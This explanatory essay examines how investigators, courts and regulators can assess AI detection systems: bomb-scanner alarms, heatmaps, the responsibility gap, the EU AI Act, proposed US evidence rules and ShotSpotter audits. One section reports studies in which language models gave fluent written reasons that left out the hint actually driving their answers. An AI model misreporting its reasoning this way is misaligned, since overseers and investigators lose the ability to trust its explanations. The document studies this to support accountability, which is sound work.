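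The investigator can start by running the same version of the software on the same data. If the score is now 0.4, something probably went wrong between the sensor and the soldier's screen. If it is 0.83 again, the threshold is worth checking. An army that had lowered the threshold from 0.85 the week before would have to explain why, because the car would not have set off an alarm under the old setting.

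Test results can show how strongly the alarm indicated a bomb, even if nobody understands the model. If testers had recorded 200 alarms with scores between 0.80 and 0.85, and only 20 of those cars held bombs, a score of 0.83 would have been weak evidence. It would have been even weaker on a real road, where bombs are rarer than in a test.

The records cannot show why the model scored this load of cement as it would a bomb when it did not do so for hundreds of other loads. Engineers can change the data and see how the score changes, but if the model is opaque, they may learn which things affect the score without finding a general reason. In that case, they cannot tell which other drivers are in danger.

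One false alarm does not prove that the scanner was faulty. If its certificate allows a false-alarm rate of 1%, about ten of every 1,000 harmless cars will set it off. Twenty false alarms in 1,000 cars would suggest a fault, since chance alone would produce that many only about once in 300 such batches. An investigator therefore needs the records of every car scanned, including those that raised no alarm. If the system deletes all records below the alarm threshold, nobody can later study a bomb it missed.

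The army or the manufacturer usually holds these records, and either might be to blame. One precaution is to give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The outside body can then detect tampering without seeing the secret data.

Sometimes the model hardly matters when reconstructing what went wrong. After police handcuffed the student with the bag of Doritos, the most useful records were the text message timestamps, which showed that staff had cancelled the alert before the principal reported it.

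### The harpoon on the fishing boat

Developers often promise that software will explain its own results. Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues give an unusually concrete example in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025). They work for the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB.

In their scenario, an officer on a submarine uses software that classifies ships in the periscope image, but it cannot determine whether one boat is civilian or military. The officer opens a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that most affected each score, and sees that the front of the boat raised the military score. He zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that the boat is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive out of its way.

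To show that this was realistic, the researchers ran a classifier on a picture of a whaling ship. The top two scores were 28% for "training ship", a mostly civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. Both labels were wrong, and the researchers suspect that the classifier's training data included no whaling ships. They made the heatmaps with a method called RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the picture and records the score. Areas that tend to be visible when the military score is high appear bright on the military heatmap. Here the harpoon raised the military score and the rigging raised the civilian one.

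The method needs no access to the inside of the model, so it can be used when a supplier keeps the model secret. But Anneken and colleagues chose the picture specially, so it shows that a heatmap can help, not how often one does. The heatmap showed the officer where to look, but the decisive step was his recognizing the harpoon. Someone who mistook it for a deck gun would have become more confident that the boat was a warship.

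A heatmap of radar data from a closed car would show the officer a bright patch on a pattern that meant nothing to him. Even so, if the patch lay over a road sign beside the car, he would have good reason to distrust the alarm. John Zech and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in 2018, in software that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. Heatmaps showed that the software was using the metal markers that hospital staff place at the edge of the image, which helped it identify the patient's hospital. A person who can't diagnose pneumonia can still see that a marker isn't part of a lung. But if the patch lay over the car's boot, the officer would learn only that the software had responded to something there.

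A heatmap can also be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned settings of image classifiers with random numbers, erasing what the classifiers had learned. Some popular heatmap methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps mostly reflected outlines in the picture. Other methods passed the test. Someone might notice that a heatmap of a photograph made no sense, but would have little chance of noticing this with radar data.

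When people cannot evaluate the evidence, past cases would probably explain the software's inference better than a heatmap. The software could list the 20 test signals most like this one and say what searches had found in each car. An officer who learned that 12 of them came from bags of cement would know what to ask the driver. But the list depends on the software's measure of similarity, which could be wrong in the same way as its score.

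### Reasons written by a language model

Newer military software can give its reasons in sentences. A language model might write that a car probably holds a bomb because it sits low, avoided the main road and stopped at a suspicious house. This is much easier to follow than a heatmap, and an analyst can check whether the car stopped there, but the stated reasons may not be what led to the conclusion.

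In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint had evidently led a model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long explanation is not evidence of honesty. These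 models date from early 2025 and the percentages will differ for later ones, but fluency is still not a good reason to assume that an explanation is faithful.

The experiment also suggests how an investigator could test the model's written reasons. If the written reason is that the car sat low, engineers can change that detail in the input and run the model again. If the conclusion stays the same, that detail was not essential to it. They can do the same with details that the explanation leaves out, such as the driver's name. These tests require the exact input and model version, so the written reasons cannot replace the other records.

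### The responsibility gap

Even with complete records, there might be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A manufacturer answers for a machine that is badly made, and an operator for using it against the instructions. When a machine learns from experience, Matthias argued, neither can fully predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Society must then give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody answers for the harm.

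Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer may have warned everyone that the weapon could make mistakes, and neither the programmer nor the commander can control what it does after learning. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

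An alarm differs from Sparrow's robot because an officer decides what to do about it. This only partly closes the responsibility gap, because different people meet Matthias's two conditions, foresight and control. The officer has control but cannot tell whether the alarm is right, while the developers know more about the scanner but were not at the road to make the decision.

Heller thinks critics exaggerate the problem. Anyone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is guilty, as with any other weapon, and the order or the programming will probably leave a trace in the system. The number of people involved doesn't matter, so long as at least one of them had the required state of mind. He imagines a weapon that kills policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer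 did. Heller says the programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting. That charge is slightly awkward, since an accomplice normally needs somebody else to have committed the crime, and this officer did not. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer.

Heller accepts that nobody is guilty when a weapon makes a mistake that no one foresaw, but he points out that people benefit from the same rule. A soldier who attacks an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, and on Heller's reading this holds even if the belief was grossly negligent. So the gap in responsibility already exists, and critics would have to show that machines make it larger.

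Commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. For civilian superiors, such as managers at a defence contractor, the standard is whether they consciously disregarded clear information. Critics worry that with so many people involved, nobody will identify the guilty subordinate, but Heller replies that a prosecutor need not name him. The trial judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2006, in the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, that it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control, although the appeals judges reversed his conviction in 2008. If no subordinate committed a crime, however, the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent or punish one.

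This is a good reply to the claim that machines create a wholly new problem, but it is less reassuring about how often the problem will occur. A tired soldier's mistake affects one car, whereas every unit with the same scanner may mistake cement for explosives. Heller says that people can hardly plead ignorance if they keep using a weapon after a first accident. That holds only if somebody keeps honest records and reads them, because armies that count a fireball as proof of a bomb may never learn that there was an accident.

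### Relying on a certified alarm

A certificate can make it easier or harder for a soldier to say that his mistake was honest. If he had read that nine out of ten alarms were right, he could sincerely believe that this car held a bomb, but if he had read that nine out of ten were wrong, he could hardly claim to have believed that about any particular car. An army that tells its troops that its detector has a low positive predictive value therefore takes away an excuse they would have had if they hadn't known.

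The US Supreme Court considered innocent reliance on a faulty system in *Herring v. United States* (2009). Police in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring because a neighbouring county's database showed a warrant for him, and they found drugs and a pistol on him. The warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. By five votes to four, the court let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had relied on the database in good faith and the error was careless but isolated. The court added that relying on a warrant system known to make routine errors might be reckless.

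That test seems sensible for alarms too, though being shot is much worse than being arrested. Relying on a certified alarm is reasonable if the certificate covers the circumstances, no better check is feasible, and nobody has reason to think the detector has got worse. Whoever caused one of these conditions to fail bears the most responsibility.

| What the records show about the cement car | Who has most to answer for |
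|---|---|
| The developer knew that cement set off the scanner and kept quiet | The developer |
| The certifiers tested it on dry roads and approved it for the rainy season | The certifiers |
| The commander heard of six false alarms that week and changed nothing | The commander |
| The instructions were to stop the car at a distance, and the soldier fired first | The soldier |
| Everyone followed the instructions, and the alarm was within the permitted error rate | Whoever accepted that rate for a lethal response |

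The last row isn't quite a responsibility gap, though it looks the most like one, because the people who approved the rate knew that some drivers would die, even if they did not know which. They had time to think, and they should have to defend their choice. Whether it was a crime is a separate question. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, has warned that blame tends to fall on the person closest to the accident, even if that person had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact to protect the rest of the car. The submarine software in the harpoon example requires a mouse click at each step and logs it. A manufacturer could use the log to shift the blame to the officer, even though it shows only that he dismissed a warning, not that he understood it.

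Courts may refuse to decide victims' claims. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 sued the United States and the makers of the ship's air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because US law bars claims arising from combat, and it extended that protection to the companies. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. So a state can compensate people when no individual is guilty, but these families waited eight years and never got a ruling on whether the system or the ship's crew had been at fault.

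### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on keeping records of such systems, but they do not apply yet. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows uses of AI that it calls "high-risk" if developers and users meet certain duties. The annex reproduced by SpringLex (2024) lists among these uses "polygraphs or similar tools" that public authorities use in migration and border control. It covers such tools only where other European or national law permits them, so the listing does not make a lie detector legal.

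The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a European Commission guide, lists as high-risk, for example, software that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during an interview and gives the border guard a credibility indicator. iBorderCtrl, which scored travellers' faces for signs of lying, would presumably count. Software that only transcribes or translates the interview is not high-risk, because it does not assess deception.

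Under the AI Act, a sensor system that detects people hidden in vehicles and sends the vehicle for a second check is high-risk, but one that flags vehicles for unusually long journeys is not, provided the alert leads to a technical inspection and implies nothing about the driver. The AI Act Service Desk adds that this stays true even if guards then carry out a routine check of the passengers. By that logic, a border scanner that flagged a car boot for explosives might fall outside the high-risk rules, although its mistakes would affect the driver just as much.

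High-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep the logs for at least six months. But for most systems, the Act does not list what the logs must contain. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, it sets minimum contents, including the input data that led to a match. An authority could therefore keep a lie detector's scores but not the video behind them, and an investigator would then be unable to rerun the software on that video.

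The Act also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias. Like the ICRC's standard for weapons, this requires them to know when the system can be trusted, but it does not clearly require anyone to be able to read the evidence.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply to border lie detectors and the other uses in that annex from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisors. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Parts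 of the EU's large migration and security databases that are in service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Two of the most important uses are mostly outside the Act. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the army's roadblock scanner. Airport security equipment comes under a separate aviation law, and the amended text published as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few of the Act's articles to products covered by such laws. Officials writing aviation standards must take the Act's requirements into account, which is weaker than having to meet them.

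### Machine evidence in American courts

In the United States, no federal rule specifically governs AI output as trial evidence. Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including any software they rely on, and to apply them reliably. But a police officer who only ran the software is not an expert, and the rule does not clearly apply to what the officer reports.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts federal rules, has proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Anyone who offers such output without an expert witness would have to show that it meets the same standards. The version revised in May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances.

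Under the draft commentary, if nobody can explain how a detector reached its result, judges should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. But an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate. Tested accuracy can therefore be enough, if somebody who knows the system will vouch for the tests and answer questions about them. Judges would also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether outsiders can reproduce the result.

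Judge Richard Sullivan, a committee member, explained the reason for wanting such a rule in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. He said there may soon be no witness who can explain how a machine learns. That "doesn't mean it's not reliable", he added, but the usual test for expert evidence would not work.

The rule may never take effect. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study it further instead of publishing the new version for comment, and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. Some commenters had said there was no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said such evidence was already appearing in criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials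 are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) summarises an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who proposes using the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, though there are many exceptions, and Bellin would extend this rule to witnesses who repeat an AI system's output. The committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software. Bellin answers that the existing exceptions are well suited to sorting good machine evidence from bad. His proposal would at least stop an officer from passing on an alarm as if it were a fact.

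### Gunshots that only microphones located

Courts have had longer to consider ShotSpotter, a system used to detect gunfire in American cities. Microphones on roofs and lampposts pick up a bang at slightly different times. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone that picks up the bang half a second before another is about 170 metres closer to the source. The system uses several such differences to calculate the location. Software classifies the sound, and an employee listens to the recording before the company alerts the police.

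The employee can judge by ear whether the sound resembles a shot, but not where it came from, because the location depends on timing that nobody can hear. The employee could therefore correct the classification without noticing that the alert gave the wrong street.

Two official audits compared alerts with what the police found. In August 2021, Chicago's inspector general reported on 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of those, or 11%. New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that officers who responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 confirmed 122 shootings, or 13%. They judged 47 alerts unfounded and could neither confirm nor rule out a shooting in the other 771.

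An unsettled alert may have been a real gunshot, since somebody who fires a gun can drive away and leave nothing behind, but critics often count these alerts as false. The share of New York alerts that were right lies between 13%, if none of the 771 unsettled ones were real shots, and 95%, if all of them were. The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%, but that figure relies on police reporting mistakes, and police who find an empty street don't know whether the alert was a mistake. Such different figures can come from the same detector because nobody ever learns the truth about most alerts. The audits do show how seldom an alert led officers to evidence of a crime, which a city needs to know when it decides whether to pay. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

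Judges have disagreed about how much to trust ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system. Nebraska's supreme court upheld the use of ShotSpotter evidence in *State v. Hill* (2014), after an expert had explained the method. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method before admitting such evidence. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a stop in Peoria, Illinois, where police had pulled over the only car leaving the area of an alert before dawn. The court compared the alert to an anonymous tip and relied also on emergency calls and other circumstances. It did not decide whether an alert alone would have been enough.

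Comparing the alarm to a tip is helpful because both are reasons to look further. But police can ask an anonymous caller to ring back, and they can hear doubt in the caller's voice. A detector's record serves the same purpose, so an alarm without a record deserves less weight than a tip.

Michael Williams spent nearly a year in a Chicago jail, accused of shooting a passenger in his car in 2020. The prosecution relied partly on a ShotSpotter alert. His lawyers said that the software had first classified the sound as a firework, and that employees had later changed the classification and the location. The company denied altering the evidence improperly. When the defence asked for a hearing on the method, prosecutors withdrew the alert, and a judge dismissed the case in July 2021 for lack of evidence. A reviewer may have good reasons to correct a machine, but a court needs to see the first result,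 the correction, who made it and why.

### Secrecy on top of opacity

Williams's lawyers could at least obtain the alert's history and argue about it, which outsiders usually can't do in national security cases. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who has advised the White House on national security law, describes this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The outer box is the secrecy that already hides much of what security agencies do from the public, and the inner box is opaque AI. Officials may be unable to explain why a system flagged somebody, and the people meant to oversee them may not know the system exists.

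Deeks worries that this will make it harder to tell whether agencies are acting lawfully and competently, and harder to get them to explain their decisions and answer for mistakes. The usual checks all become weaker. Members of Congress may lack the time or expertise to question a classified system, judges tend to defer to the government on security, and journalists depend on leaks.

The two boxes need different remedies. Giving an inspector a security clearance opens the outer box, but the inspector then sees only a score and a threshold, as the officer did. Better explanations or blind tests help with the inner box, but only for people allowed to see the results. For instance, TSA's leaders could not read the classified audit of their own airport screening.

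In a 2023 article for Lawfare, Deeks suggested regulating the riskiest security uses of AI the way American law regulates covert action, which the president must approve and report to the intelligence committees in Congress. Under similar rules for a bomb detector linked to strikes, a senior official would have to sign off on its use, and a few members of Congress would know it exists. This would help most in the case in the last row of the table above, where nobody broke the rules and the important decision was to accept an error rate. It would help less with a single wrong strike, because the committees would not normally see the sensor data and the officials responsible for the system would write the reports.

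Agencies can fairly reply that an enemy who learns how a detector fails will exploit the flaw. But secrecy can also protect the people at fault, and *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows how hard it is for a court to tell the difference. After a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The government refused, saying the aircraft had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When one victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000, it described an engine fire and maintenance that had not been done, and contained little about the secret equipment.
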